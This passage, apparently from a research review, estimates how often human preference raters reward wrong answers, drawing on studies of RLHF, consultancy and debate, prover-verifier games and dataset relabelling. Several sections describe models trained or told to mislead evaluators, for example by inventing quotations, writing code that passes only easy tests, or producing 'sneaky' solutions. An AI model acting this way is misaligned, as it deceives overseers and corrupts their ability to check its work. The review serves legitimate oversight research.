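The researchers normalised the features, so one unit is a typical difference between two answers, not a single citation. Users seem to have rewarded irrelevant citations about as much as supporting ones. Someone who had opened the links would presumably have valued the two kinds differently.

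The last two coefficients are uncertain, partly because a language model sorted the citations into supporting, irrelevant and contradicting. The analysis also covered only about 800 conversations, which gives each coefficient a margin of error of roughly 0.14 or more, so supporting citations could still matter noticeably more than irrelevant ones. Miroyan and colleagues also stress that the results are correlations. Answers with many citations may be more thorough in other ways, and users may prefer them for that reason.

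The votes have no gold labels, so they can't be used to measure how often users chose the wrong answer. When three experts relabelled 100 of the comparisons, they agreed with users 68% of the time, excluding ties. Only about 19% of the prompts were simple factual questions, and on those the coefficient for length was less than half as large, at 0.156. Users who want a single fact evidently care less about getting a long answer, so length should cause fewer errors on these questions.

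### Choosing an answer known to be false

Some raters prefer a false answer without being fooled by it. Bar-Or Nirman, Weizman and Azaria (2024), in *Fool Me, Fool Me*, tested this by telling participants in advance what was false. Each of the four experiments had about 75 participants on Mechanical Turk, who each made five choices between ChatGPT responses. In two experiments, participants then had to say whether a sentence in their chosen response was true, and wait 30 seconds if they got it wrong.

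| Options | Question afterwards | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Same response with its false statements marked or unmarked | No | 60% preferred unmarked |
| Same response with its false statements marked or unmarked | Yes | 51% preferred unmarked |
| Admission of ignorance or false answer | No | 70% preferred the false answer |
| Admission of ignorance or false answer | Yes | 68% preferred the false answer |

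The paper's abstract describes the first result, 61%, as a preference for unmarked falsehoods, but both versions contained the same false statements, so nobody chose a falsehood over a truth. The marked version had true sentences in bold and underlined, and false ones crossed out in grey. Participants said it was convenient for checking facts but the plain version looked neater. The preference for the plain version almost disappeared once they knew that a question would follow. The experiment therefore measures how much untidy formatting people will accept for the sake of accuracy, and has little bearing on how often they are fooled.

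The other two experiments come closer to a preference label. Participants were told that one response admitted ignorance and the other gave false information about a recent event, and they chose the false one about 70% of the time. In the earlier formula, e = kt + (1 − k)g, a rater who always recognises the better answer has k = 1, so e equals t, the probability of choosing the worse one anyway. If everyone had understood the instructions, t would be about 0.7. That figure can't be applied to mixed pairs, because the better response here admitted ignorance instead of giving a correct answer.

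When participants in the last experiment chose the false answer, they judged the follow-up sentence correctly 85% of the time. If those who didn't know the truth guessed between true and false, about 70% knew it. That would mean that in around 48% of all choices (0.68 × 0.70), participants preferred an answer they knew was false. Even that may be too high, since participants could have learned over five rounds what kind of sentence to expect.

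The result also depended heavily on who took part. In the last experiment, people with a bachelor's degree chose the false answer 76% of the time, and everyone else about 15%, though the second figure comes from only 54 choices. A different mix of participants could have reversed the overall preference.

Participants in all four experiments by Bar-Or Nirman and colleagues rated accuracy as more important than confidence when asked directly. A developer might therefore change some of these labels by telling raters to put an honest "I don't know" above an invented answer, but this instruction wouldn't help a rater who can't tell that the answer is invented.

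## Whether raters err more when models are trained or told to convince them

An error rate depends on both the raters and the answers they judge. If a new model makes different mistakes, the same raters may miss more of them even when they are just as careful.

Training a model on raters' approval can increase the share of its mistakes that raters tend to miss. Suppose 80% of a model's wrong answers contain an obvious mistake and the other 20% contain a subtle one. If raters accept 20% of the answers with obvious mistakes and 70% of those with subtle ones, they accept 30% of the wrong answers overall (0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.7). If the developer then trains the model to imitate only the accepted answers, subtle mistakes will make up 47% of the next version's wrong answers (0.14 / 0.30), and raters will accept 43% of its wrong answers. After another round, they will accept 58%.

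The false positive rate can rise like this even while training makes more of the answers right. If half of the original answers were right and raters accepted 80% of those, 73% of the next version's answers will be right, and wrong answers that raters accept will fall from 15% to 12% of all answers. Judging the effect of training therefore requires measuring both how convincing the wrong answers are and how many there are.

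### Approval before and after RLHF

Wen and colleagues measured the effect on human evaluators in two tasks. In the first, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. The 35 evaluators, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, could read the passage and had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the second, a programming task, 10 students, mainly of computer science or electronic engineering, had ten minutes to judge a program and could run it on their own tests.

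The researchers first hired 45 people for the questions and 20 for the programs. After a training phase, they dropped those who made too many mistakes, agreed blindly with the model, wrote careless tests or submitted judgments that read as if ChatGPT had written them. Without this screening, the raters would probably have accepted more wrong answers.

Both models were small, with about seven billion parameters. The researchers trained the question-answering model, a version of Llama 2, with two different rewards. One came from a task-specific reward model trained on human verdicts on answers to similar questions, and the other from a general reward model trained on votes from Chatbot Arena. For code, they had too few human judgments to train a reward model, so they rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests for its problem. They chose this rule because evaluators in a pilot study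 wrote only 2.4 simple tests per program on average. Passing the two easiest tests correlated with the evaluators' verdicts at 0.59, close to the 0.63 between one evaluator and another, while true correctness correlated with their verdicts at only 0.49.

In each task, evaluators judged the model's answers to 250 questions before and after training, without knowing which version had written them. Both versions were right on about 100 questions, both were wrong on about 100, and only one was right on the other 50. The false positive rates use only the questions that both versions got wrong. For the overall error rates, the researchers reweighted the judgments to match the full set of questions.

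| | Questions, task-specific reward | Questions, general reward | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| False positive rate before | 41.0% | 46.7% | 29.6% |
| False positive rate after | 65.1% | 70.2% | 47.9% |
| Change in points | +24.1 | +23.5 | +18.3 |
| Overall error rate before | 42.9% | 40.8% | 31.3% |
| Overall error rate after | 58.5% | 48.2% | 45.7% |
| Change in points | +15.6 | +7.4 | +14.4 |
| Change in share of answers approved, in points | +6.0 | +9.4 | +14.3 |

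These changes are in percentage points, although the paper's abstract writes them as percentages. Relative to their starting values, the false positive rates rose by 50% to 62%. If one person judged each answer, each rise has a margin of error of about 13 points, so the rise on code could plausibly be from 5 to 32 points. The two starting rates for question answering also suggest some imprecision, because they differ by almost six points for the same starting model on different sets of questions.

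Greater leniency alone probably doesn't explain the higher false positive rate, because more lenient evaluators would also have approved noticeably more right answers. In the three comparisons, approved wrong answers rose by about 11, 8 and 14 points as a share of all answers, while approved right answers changed by about −5, +1 and 0. These figures come from the changes in the approval and error rates, assuming the model's accuracy stayed the same. Approving one more wrong answer raises both rates, while approving one more right answer raises the approval rate and lowers the error rate. Half the sum of the two changes is therefore the increase in approved wrong answers, and half the difference (approval minus error) is the increase in approved right answers.

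After the model was trained with the task-specific reward, evaluators choosing between two answers were wrong 58.5% of the time, with a margin of at least six points, which is worse than random guessing. The model's arguments therefore seem to have drawn them towards the wrong answer.

The evaluators worked at least as hard on the trained models' answers. On question answering, they used the full three minutes both before and after training. On code, they spent slightly longer after training (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests. The error rate rose for most evaluators, including 71% and 76% of those in the two question-answering comparisons and nine of the ten programmers. The statistical evidence is weaker for code (p = 0.049, against 0.003 for both question-answering comparisons) because there were so few programmers.

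Before training, the model's wrong programs usually failed the first test that an evaluator wrote. After training, some wrong programs passed every test the evaluator tried, typically three to five. One completely convinced an evaluator by passing four tests, but it passed only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests. One would expect this from a model rewarded for passing easy tests. When answering questions, the model invented evidence both before and after training, but after training the evidence was more relevant and more consistent with its conclusion. In one case, the trained model made up a quotation full of economic statistics, and the evaluator cited those statistics as the reason for agreeing.

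The researchers also trained models with true correctness as the reward and had evaluators judge answers to 160 of the 250 questions. Accuracy improved, and the false positive rate rose much less than with the imperfect rewards. So the quality of the reward seems to matter more than reinforcement learning itself.

### What the models and reward models could not see

*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, 2026) examines the code behind these results and argues that the training was unrealistic. In the question-answering task, the reward models received the question, the two possible answers and the model's argument, but not the story. They could therefore score how plausible the argument sounded, but had little basis for scoring whether it was true.

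The code also cut each story the model saw in training to fewer than 500 tokens, when the passages averaged about 5,000. Chandna and colleagues asked GPT-4o whether each shortened story still contained the information needed to answer the question, and it judged that 86% to 88% did not. A model that answered all the answerable questions correctly and guessed on the others would be right only about 57% of the time. The model in training therefore had little room to become more accurate, though it could still gain by learning to sound right.

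When Chandna and colleagues repeated the original training, the model gave the same letter, either A or B, on about 98% of questions. Even the published starting model chose B 88.5% of the time. This affects what kind of wrong answers the evaluators saw. A model that uses the story to answer will make most of its errors on hard questions, while a model that always chooses B will be wrong on about half of all questions, easy or hard, and has to invent support for its choice.

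The programming task had similar problems. The code truncated about 30% to 35% of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens. Chandna and colleagues suggest that this limit may have encouraged dense programs that people find harder to read. The objection is less serious here than for the questions, because most descriptions were complete and the reward came from running the program on real tests.

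The critics then ran a corrected version of the question-answering experiment with the general reward. They gave both the model and the reward model the full story, replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, and had the model reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% before training to 72% after, whereas in the original experiment it went from roughly 52% to 50%.

Because the new set-up changed several things at once, Chandna and colleagues also ran it with the original shortened stories and uninformed reward model. Accuracy stayed near chance, which suggests that the missing text was the main reason the original model didn't improve. In the original, accuracy also fell as the reward rose, and Chandna and colleagues attribute this fall entirely to the missing text. Their own test doesn't support that, because accuracy no longer fell even though the text was still missing. The new model or the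 added reasoning must have played a part.

In an online discussion of the critique, Wen and the other original researchers defended their design. They said that popular reinforcement-learning software often truncates text, and that many companies can't afford to train on long documents even if the largest laboratories can. They had withheld the story from the task-specific reward model to imitate people who lack time to check a long article, and pointed to earlier experiments in which the judges couldn't read the story either. They also said that intention is a matter of degree, and stand by their claim that the misleading behaviour was unintended.

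The reply is only partly convincing. Developers with limited budgets might well shorten documents, but few would knowingly train a model on questions it can't answer from the text it receives. The judges in the earlier experiments also had help that the reward models lacked, such as quotations that software had checked against the story. Chandna and colleagues say the paper never mentions these features of the design. That is slightly unfair, since an appendix lists the inputs to each training stage and no story is among them, but the paper doesn't discuss the consequences.

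The critique weakens the claim that ordinary RLHF makes wrong answers more convincing, at least for questions about a passage. It doesn't change how often the evaluators accepted these wrong answers, because they had the whole story and could run the programs. The comparison still shows that people can accept many more wrong answers after a model has trained against a judge that can't check its answers. Training on some factual questions may be like this, where the reward model has no document to consult and relies only on what it learned earlier.

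Chandna and colleagues didn't repeat the human study, so nobody knows how convincing the corrected model's wrong answers would be. The corrected model's accuracy was 72%, so if evaluators accepted 70.2% of its wrong answers, as in the original experiment, accepted wrong answers would make up about 20% of all answers. That compares with about 22% before the original training and 35% after it. Training could therefore make each mistake harder to spot and still slightly reduce the number of mistakes evaluators accept. The critics consider the underlying risk plausible, especially for future models, and object mainly to the size of the reported effects.

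### Judges advised by one side

Other researchers have told models to argue for wrong answers, so the persuasion is clearly intentional. In a set-up called consultancy, a judge chooses between two answers and can consult a single adviser, who argues for an answer assigned at random. The judge knows that the adviser argues for the wrong answer half the time.

In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) asked judges hard questions about science-fiction stories that the judges couldn't read. The judges could question an adviser for as many rounds as they liked, and could trust that any highlighted quotation was genuine. The nineteen participants were mostly members of New York University's debate team and the researchers themselves. The adviser was either one of the participants or GPT-4.

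*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar experiment with 21 judges selected from 30 recruits. GPT-4-Turbo wrote 16 versions of each argument, and another model chose the one most likely to persuade. The judges were wrong in 22% of consultancies. Half of the advice was wrong, and the judges did worse with wrong advice than with right advice, so they must have accepted more than 22% and at most 44% of the wrong advice.

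| Adviser | Judges accepted wrong advice | Judges rejected right advice | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled human debaters (Michael and colleagues) | 40% | about 12% | 74% |
| GPT-4 (Michael and colleagues) | 13% | 26% | 80% |
| GPT-4-Turbo, most persuasive of 16 (Khan and colleagues) | 22% to 44% | 0% to 22% | 78% |

Judges in a 2023 study were better at recognising when GPT-4 was lying than when it was right. Michael and colleagues suggest that a badly told lie can expose a dishonest adviser, but judges can't be sure that an adviser who never slips is honest. They add that training for helpfulness and honesty may have made GPT-4 a poor liar. There were only 76 sessions with GPT-4, so the 13% has a margin of error of about 11 percentage points. The results with human debaters are probably a better guide to what a more skilled model could achieve, though these judges also knew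 to expect deception.

In both experiments, judges went wrong mainly because they failed to get key evidence out of an adviser who was hiding it. Michael and colleagues found this in 52% of the mistaken sessions with human advisers, while rhetoric and style misled judges in only 8%. Preference raters face a similar difficulty when an answer leaves out an inconvenient fact, and they usually can't question the model about it.

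Judges who couldn't read the story accepted only 13% of GPT-4's wrong advice, while Wen and colleagues' evaluators, who could, accepted more than 40% of wrong answers even before RLHF. Differences in the setup may explain this. The judges had no three-minute limit, could ask questions, and knew that half of the advice was wrong. They also didn't have to search a long text to check whether a quotation was real. Access to the source seems to help less than one might expect when people don't have time to use it.

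Khan and colleagues also varied how persuasive the advisers were, by choosing the best argument from a larger or smaller number of attempts. As the advisers became more persuasive, the language models judging them became less accurate, because the selection improved arguments for wrong answers more than arguments for right ones. This is the selection effect described at the start of the section, and here it occurred without any training. People judged only the most persuasive advisers, so the study can't show how much people's error rate rose. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024), the judges were also language models, but the adviser could choose which answer to defend. The judges found the adviser equally convincing whether it had chosen the right answer or the wrong one.

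Preference raters normally see two answers, which may make them harder to fool. When two advisers argued for opposite answers and could criticise each other (debate), people were right 84% of the time with human debaters and 88% with GPT-4-Turbo, about ten points better than with one adviser (consultancy). With GPT-4 debaters in 2023, the second adviser made no clear difference (78% against 80%). In Khan and colleagues' tests, model judges were more accurate when the debaters were more persuasive, because persuasiveness helped the side with the right answer more. But two ordinary answers to a prompt don't rebut each other, so comparing a right answer with a wrong one lies somewhere between consultancy and debate.

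Wen and colleagues' results for code allow a rough estimate of how training affects raters' choices between a correct program and a wrong one. Chandna and colleagues measured the starting model's accuracy at about 35%. Together with the published error rates, this implies that evaluators approved about 65% of correct programs before training and 58% after it. If their impressions of correct and wrong programs follow normal distributions with equal spread, as in the earlier example, the share of pairs in which they choose the wrong program would rise from about 25% to about 43%. The estimate combines figures from slightly different sets of questions and ignores what a rater can learn by comparing two programs. It still suggests that seeing a correct program next to the wrong one wouldn't cancel the increase in errors caused by training.

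### Advice that people expect to be right

A judge in a consultancy who knows that half of the advice is wrong has reason to be suspicious. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that a user reviewing one model's answer is in a similar position, but users don't usually assume that the model is wrong half the time.

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, gave 192 online participants difficult questions that GPT-4 answered correctly 75% of the time, and told them the model was usually but not always right. Someone who always deferred to the model would score 75% but accept every one of its wrong answers. Participants could talk to the model freely, and half of them first read its arguments for both possible answers. Reading both arguments made people more accurate when the model was wrong, but not more accurate overall.

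In a second experiment, participants read long answers from GPT-4 and then researched the questions online. Afterwards they were more confident in the model's answers, even the wrong ones. Some also had research guidance from the model, which didn't help overall. Recchia and colleagues think that people may favour evidence for an answer they already expect to be right. If so, giving preference raters more time to search may reduce their errors less than expected, and may leave them more confident in the wrong judgments they still make.

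They also reanalysed an earlier experiment in which people who consulted a model did better than either the model or people working alone. On questions of factual knowledge, participants who went beyond a single exchange with the model were less likely to be right. Participants may therefore have succeeded by simply answering when they knew the answer and deferring to the model when they didn't. This habit doesn't protect raters from a convincing wrong answer to a question they can't answer themselves.

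A rater's own beliefs can have the same effect as trust in the model. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people judged claims about COVID-19 after consulting a model that argued for a randomly assigned side. When the model argued for what they already believed, their accuracy hardly changed, going from 60.0% to 61.3%. Consulting the model also tended to make people more confident, whether they were right or wrong.

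### Solutions that nobody wrote to be read

Raters can also make more mistakes when a model was not rewarded for persuading them. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a model from the GPT-4 family on grade-school mathematics, rewarding it only for correct final answers. Its accuracy rose, but its solutions grew longer, solved each problem in several ways and eventually became largely unintelligible.

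The OpenAI researchers asked 75 contractors to judge solutions in 45 seconds each, without scratch paper or a calculator. They showed equal numbers of right and wrong solutions and excluded four contractors who did no better than chance. They collected 15,983 judgments, far more than the other human experiments described here. Contractors judged the trained model's solutions less accurately and more slowly than the original model's, especially on problems that the model couldn't reliably solve. The paper charts the accuracies but doesn't state the percentages. It also doesn't separate accepted wrong solutions from rejected right ones, so some of the extra mistakes may come from contractors who ran out of time and guessed.

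This seems to conflict with Wen and colleagues' finding that training on true correctness did little harm, but the difference in time limits may explain why. A programmer with ten minutes can run a badly written program, but someone with 45 seconds can't finish reading a solution that works through a problem three times.

Kirchner and colleagues then tried to make the solutions easier to check. In each round, they trained a smaller model, the verifier, to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones. They then trained the larger model, the prover, to play two roles: a helpful one, rewarded for correct solutions that the verifier scored highly, and a "sneaky" one, rewarded for incorrect solutions that the verifier scored highly. Next they trained the verifier on a mixture that included the new solutions, which made it harder to fool. Over the rounds, contractors judged the helpful solutions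 more accurately and faster, and by the end they did as well as on the original model's solutions. The prover was more accurate than at the start, but less accurate than the model trained only on correctness.

The sneaky solutions are the closest match to the output of a model trained to deceive people, but the evidence on them is weak. In an earlier pilot study, ten contractors had one minute per solution, and they spotted fewer of the wrong solutions from later rounds than from earlier ones. The researchers call this pilot potentially flawed because the contractors saw the rounds in order over a month. The true effect is larger than it appeared if the contractors improved with practice, and smaller if they became tired or bored.

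The same pilot included a prover with no assigned role, which was rewarded only for convincing the verifier, much as in RLHF with a weak reward model. The researchers continued each round until the prover was right less than 20% of the time. Contractors' accuracy on its solutions didn't change significantly from round to round. But the pilot had only ten contractors and the same design flaw, so this is too little evidence to conclude that such training leaves people's judgment unaffected.

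*Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) describes a later method that leaves the problem-solving model unchanged and trains a second model to rewrite its solutions to be easier to check. This avoids the loss of accuracy, but the researchers leave measurements with human readers to future work.

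## The share of labels that reward a wrong answer

The share of a dataset's labels that reward a wrong answer depends on the wrong-choice rate, how many pairs are mixed, and how many contain two wrong answers. The wrong-choice rate covers only mixed pairs, so a rate of 20% doesn't mean that 20% of all labels reward a wrong answer.

### From a rate to a total

The table applies the earlier formulas, d·e and d·e + b, to two independent answers from the same model.

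| Model is right | Mixed pairs, d | Both wrong, b | Wrong above right, e = 0.2 | Winner wrong, e = 0.2 | Wrong above right, e = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% of the time | 18% | 1% | 3.6% | 4.6% | 7.2% |
| 80% | 32% | 4% | 6.4% | 10.4% | 12.8% |
| 50% | 50% | 25% | 10% | 35% | 20% |
| 20% | 32% | 64% | 6.4% | 70.4% | 12.8% |

A model that is right 80% of the time and one that is right 20% of the time produce equally many pairs with one right and one wrong answer, so raters rank a wrong answer above a right one equally often for both models. But the preferred answer is wrong in about 10% of labels for the better model and 70% for the worse one, because the worse model produces many more pairs in which both answers are wrong.

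If both answers in a pair come independently from one model, at most half of the pairs are mixed, meaning one answer is right and the other is wrong. Pairing a strong model with a weak one can produce more mixed pairs. If one model is right 90% of the time and the other 20%, 74% of pairs are mixed. If raters prefer the wrong answer in 20% of those mixed pairs (e = 0.2), about 15% of all labels rank a wrong answer above a right one.

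Shared difficulty has the opposite effect. Let p be the model's average accuracy, and let v be the variance, across prompts, of its chance of answering correctly. Then

d = 2p(1 − p) − 2v and b = (1 − p)² + v.

Suppose a model is always right on 80% of prompts and right half the time on the rest. Its accuracy is 90% and v is 0.04, so 10% of pairs have one right and one wrong answer, and 5% have two wrong answers. With e = 0.2, 2% of labels rank a wrong answer above a right one, and 7% have a wrong winner. If the model were instead 90% accurate on every prompt, these shares would be 3.6% and 4.6%.

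Researchers can measure d directly if they have many checked answers to each prompt. Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, released such a collection in Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), a benchmark for reward models. According to *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026), the collection has 2,555 prompts with 32 answers each, drawn from tests with verifiable answers. If k of the 32 answers are right, k(32 − k) of the 496 possible pairs are mixed, with one right answer and one wrong. If two prompts each have 16 right answers, 52% of their pairs are mixed. If one has 30 right answers and the other has 2, overall accuracy is still 50%, but only 12% of the pairs are mixed.

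### When only subtle errors remain

A better model doesn't necessarily lead to far fewer wrong labels, because e may rise as the model improves. Suppose a model is right half the time. Of its wrong answers, 80% contain an obvious mistake, for which e is 0.1, and 20% contain a subtle one, for which e is 0.6. Overall, e is 0.2, and 10% of labels rank a wrong answer above a right one.

Now suppose training removes nearly all the obvious mistakes but few of the subtle ones, so 2% of answers have an obvious mistake and 8% have a subtle one. The model is right 90% of the time, but e has risen to 0.5. Since 18% of pairs are mixed, 9% of labels still rank a wrong answer above a right one. The model makes a fifth as many mistakes as before, but these labels are only a tenth less common. The share of labels in which the preferred answer is wrong falls much further, from 35% to 10%, because few pairs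 now contain two wrong answers.

On hard tasks, the share can grow even if e stays the same. With e = 0.2, the share rises from 6.4% to 10% as a model's accuracy improves from 20% to 50%.

### Labels that reward models dispute

Some researchers have looked for wrong labels in existing datasets without checking the answers. In *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) trained ten reward models on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons, each with the data in a different random order. For about 25% of the training pairs, the ten models' average score was higher for the answer the rater had rejected, even though the models had been trained on the rater's choice.

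The researchers then sorted the pairs by this average and trained a new reward model on each tenth of the data. Models trained on the lowest fifth did worse than random guessing on held-out labels, and those trained on the next fifth did about as well as guessing. Wang and colleagues call these two groups of pairs incorrect and ambiguous. Reversing the labels in the lowest fifth improved the resulting reward models. GPT-4 agreed with the original label on only 16.4% of the 500 validation pairs with the lowest averages, compared with 95.6% of the 500 with the highest.

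"Incorrect" here means that a label contradicts the pattern in the other labels, not that someone checked the answers and found the chosen one wrong. Zhang, Jing and colleagues (2025), in *Two Minds Better Than One*, sorted the same dataset in a similar way. In one of the pairs that their reward model fitted badly, the rater had preferred advice on hiding evidence to a refusal. Most people would object to that choice, but it doesn't show that the rater was mistaken about a fact.

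Reward models make mistakes too, so the 25% would not be the raters' error rate even if every pair had a right choice. If the ten models together were right on 85% of pairs and their errors were independent of the raters', the earlier correction for imperfect experts would put the raters' error rate at about 14%. That rate would be 8% if the models were right on 80% of pairs, and 22% if they were right on 95%. The errors aren't independent, though, because the models learned from these labels.

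The labels that a reward model fits worst are a better guide to random mistakes than to mistakes many raters share. Zhang and colleagues reversed 40% of the labels in a training set at random, then looked at the 40% of pairs that an ordinary reward model fitted worst. Of those pairs, 78% had reversed labels, so the method found most of the artificial errors. But if many raters prefer polished wrong answers, the reward model will learn to score those answers higher too, and the method will miss those labels.

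Published noise rates for other datasets are often higher. Zhang and colleagues reprint estimates from Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024) that range from 15% to 42% across five public datasets. For the Reddit summaries, the range is 21.3% to 27%. The 27% matches the rate at which OpenAI's researchers disagreed with each other about the summaries, so it may be a disagreement rate. If so, the error rate would be only about 16% by the earlier formula. These errors would also be about the summaries' overall quality, not just their factual accuracy.

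### Relabelling with better tools

Other projects relabel the pairs. For *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) collected 40 million preference pairs, mostly from more than 40 public sources, and kept 26 million to train a series of reward models. The discarded 35% is not a human error rate. Language models wrote prompts or answers in more than 99% of the pairs and supplied many of the original labels, and the researchers add that not all the discarded pairs are wrong.

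A smaller comparison within the project is more informative. Fewer than 20 trained annotators produced gold labels for part of the data. They had to check facts with a search engine and have a language model run code, but they made the final decision themselves. The researchers then compared these gold labels with labels produced for the same pairs by other methods.

| Method | Agreement on objective pairs | Agreement on subjective pairs |
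|---|---|---|
| Language models alone | 75% | 63% |
| People without language models | 81% | 76% |
| Language models with human curation | 87% | 77% |
| The same, with similar human-labelled examples | 93% | 84% |

If the gold labels were always right, people without language models would have erred on 19% of the objective pairs. If the gold labels were right 95% of the time and the errors were independent, their error rate would be about 16%. The gold labels may be biased towards the methods that used language models, because the people who made the labels had often consulted such models too.

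This isn't a wrong-choice rate either, since an objective pair can contain two right answers or two wrong ones. The annotators spent between ten seconds and five minutes on each pair and discarded the pairs they couldn't decide, which probably removed many of the questions that raters would have gotten wrong most often.

### Labels based on correctness

*JudgeBench* (2024) labels each pair of answers by which one is objectively correct, so the labels don't depend on taste. It has 350 difficult pairs covering knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and code, according to *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025). *JudgeBench* calls crowd preferences a poor guide to correctness on such tasks, but it measures how well language models judge the answers, not how well people do.

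The models' results suggest that some subjects are harder to judge than others. In tests that Liu and colleagues reported in 2025, GPT-4o chose the right answer on 59.8% of the pairs. OpenAI's o3-mini, at its highest reasoning setting, scored 86.2% overall, but 100% on code and only 67.5% on knowledge. A model can trace what a program does, but it can't work out a fact it never learned. People may have the same difficulty, although a rater with enough time can look the fact up. If so, error rates measured on code and mathematics would underestimate how often raters are wrong on questions whose answers are harder to check.

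Frick and colleagues' benchmark includes verified answers and about 16,000 human preference votes from Chatbot Arena. The votes and the verified answers cover different prompts, so the data don't show how often voters preferred a wrong answer to a right one. Reward-model scores can't show this either. One Skywork reward model predicted 77.3% of the votes and identified the correct answer in 83.4% of the verified comparisons. Its lower score on the votes could reflect voters' mistakes, but it could also reflect differences of taste or pairs in which neither answer was better.

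Frick and colleagues also used reward models in RLHF runs and let users of a public platform judge the resulting language models. This tests how well a benchmark predicts what users will like. A reward model that gives high scores to convincing errors could still do well in these judgments if those errors convince users too.

### Who votes, and how their standards change

Volunteers on public sites choose their own prompts, which can raise or lower the error rate. Someone who asks about an unfamiliar disease is much easier to fool than a programmer who has already solved the problem they give the two models. A small group can also have a large influence on the total. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026), a study of Chatbot Arena, found that the most active 1% of voter identifiers accounted for 22% of the votes between models whose versions stayed fixed.

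Careless votes pull any wrong-choice rate towards 50%. If a share h of voters choose at random and the rest choose the wrong answer at rate e, the combined rate is (1 − h)e + h/2. Attention checks on RSI Arena suggested that about 7% of responses were inattentive. With h = 0.07 and e = 0.2, the combined rate is about 22%, so careless votes add only about two percentage points.

Even a small share of hostile votes can bias the labels towards one model. Suppose some voters recognise an anonymous model and always vote for it, and their votes make up 5% of those on its mixed pairs. If the other voters choose the wrong answer 20% of the time, the overall wrong-choice rate is 24% when the favoured model is wrong and 19% when it is right. The average changes little, but the labels reward that model's mistakes more often than its rivals'. Attention checks wouldn't catch these voters, who may be paying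 close attention.

Raters' standards can also drift. Chen and colleagues analysed 1.26 million Arena votes from May 2023 to August 2024, all comparing fixed versions of models. For the same pair of models, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by an average of 1.71 percentage points a month, against an overall mean of 17.1%. The share rose in all 14 pairs that had many votes in both 2023 and 2024, from 15.5% to 23.3% overall.

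A change in who was voting doesn't fully explain the rise, because the share rose by 1.90 points a month among voters whom the researchers could follow for at least a month. However, the researchers tracked voters by identifiers that come from network addresses, so one identifier can cover several people. The share also rose by 1.30 points a month on easy English prompts, so harder prompts are unlikely to be the whole explanation either.

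When voters did choose an answer, they seem to have chosen much as before. In 2024, the stronger model's share of those votes showed no trend, with a 95% margin of about 1.9 points either way over seven months. This suggests that the drift has more effect on which pairs voters reject than on which answer they prefer. Opposite changes could still have cancelled out in the average. The vote data also didn't include the text of the answers, so the study can't show whether voters noticed more errors or simply expected more.

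If voters become stricter, the quality of a dataset can change even if e stays at 20%. Suppose a model is right half the time, its answers are independent, and the developer drops every "both are bad" vote. If voters use that option on half of the pairs where both answers are wrong, and on no other pairs, 26% of the remaining labels have a wrong winner. If they use it on 80% of those pairs, the figure falls to 19%. But the share of labels that rank a wrong answer above a right one rises slightly, from 11% to 12.5%, because fewer labels remain. Real voters presumably also reject some pairs that contain a right answer.

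### How far automatic checks have replaced raters

Developers often don't need preference labels for mathematics and code. Liu and colleagues describe how the result of an automatic check can serve directly as the reward in reinforcement learning, but add that simple rules often can't capture more complex preferences. During their own labelling, they found language models more efficient and reliable than human annotators on mathematics and coding problems, partly because the annotators weren't experts in every area.

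Developers still used human labels at the end of 2025. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), NVIDIA's training recipe for a family of reasoning models, includes an RLHF stage with a reward model trained on 82,000 preference pairs. About 10,000 came from HelpSteer2 and 40,000 from HelpSteer3, which includes expert labels for science and code. If the developers used all of both datasets, people labelled about 61% of the pairs. The developers also created pairs without raters by having a stronger model write a bad answer and a weaker one write a good answer.

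This is one stage of one published recipe, and it doesn't show how much other developers rely on human labels.

Automatic checks also change which mistakes remain. Suppose half of all mixed pairs are easy to check automatically, and people choose the wrong answer on 15% of those and 35% of the rest. If people label every mixed pair, 25% of the labels are wrong. If a perfect automatic check labels the easy half instead, 17.5% of all the labels are wrong, but the error rate on the pairs people still judge is 35%.

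### Ranges by subject

The ranges below combine the human error rates from earlier sections with two alternative assumptions about the share of pairs that are mixed, meaning one answer is right and the other is wrong. One column uses 18%, the share expected from independent answers by a model that is right 90% of the time. The other uses 50%, the highest share that independent answers from one model can produce.

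| Subject | Assumed e | Wrong above right, d = 18% | Wrong above right, d = 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short programs | 15% to 43% | 3% to 8% | 8% to 22% |
| Final answers to competition mathematics | 16% to 38% | 3% to 7% | 8% to 19% |
| General factual questions with planted errors | 17% to 58% | 3% to 10% | 9% to 29% |
| Research-level proofs | Unknown | None | None |
| Changes to whole software projects | Unknown | None | None |

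The share of labels with a wrong winner is 1 percentage point higher than the figures for d = 18% and 25 percentage points higher than those for d = 50%. Shared difficulty would reduce the number of mixed pairs, so the true share of labels that rank a wrong answer above a right one could be below every range in the table.

The lower figure for programs comes from the majority votes in CodePrefBench, with undecided pairs counted as wrong half the time. The upper figure comes from a small experiment with ChatGPT's explanations, and it matches the rough estimate for the programs that Wen and colleagues' model wrote after RLHF.

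The mathematics figures are conversions, because Zhu and colleagues' participants judged one answer at a time. Suppose a rater judges both answers separately, picks the one they accept, and guesses if the two verdicts are the same. Then

e = (f + m)/2,

where f is the false positive rate and m is the share of right answers that the rater rejects. About half the answers in the experiment were wrong, so its overall error rates of 16% and 19% can stand in for e. If the wrong answer always looked better whenever the verdicts matched, e could be as high as 38%. The problems included many that a language model had misjudged, so these rates may be too high for typical competition questions.

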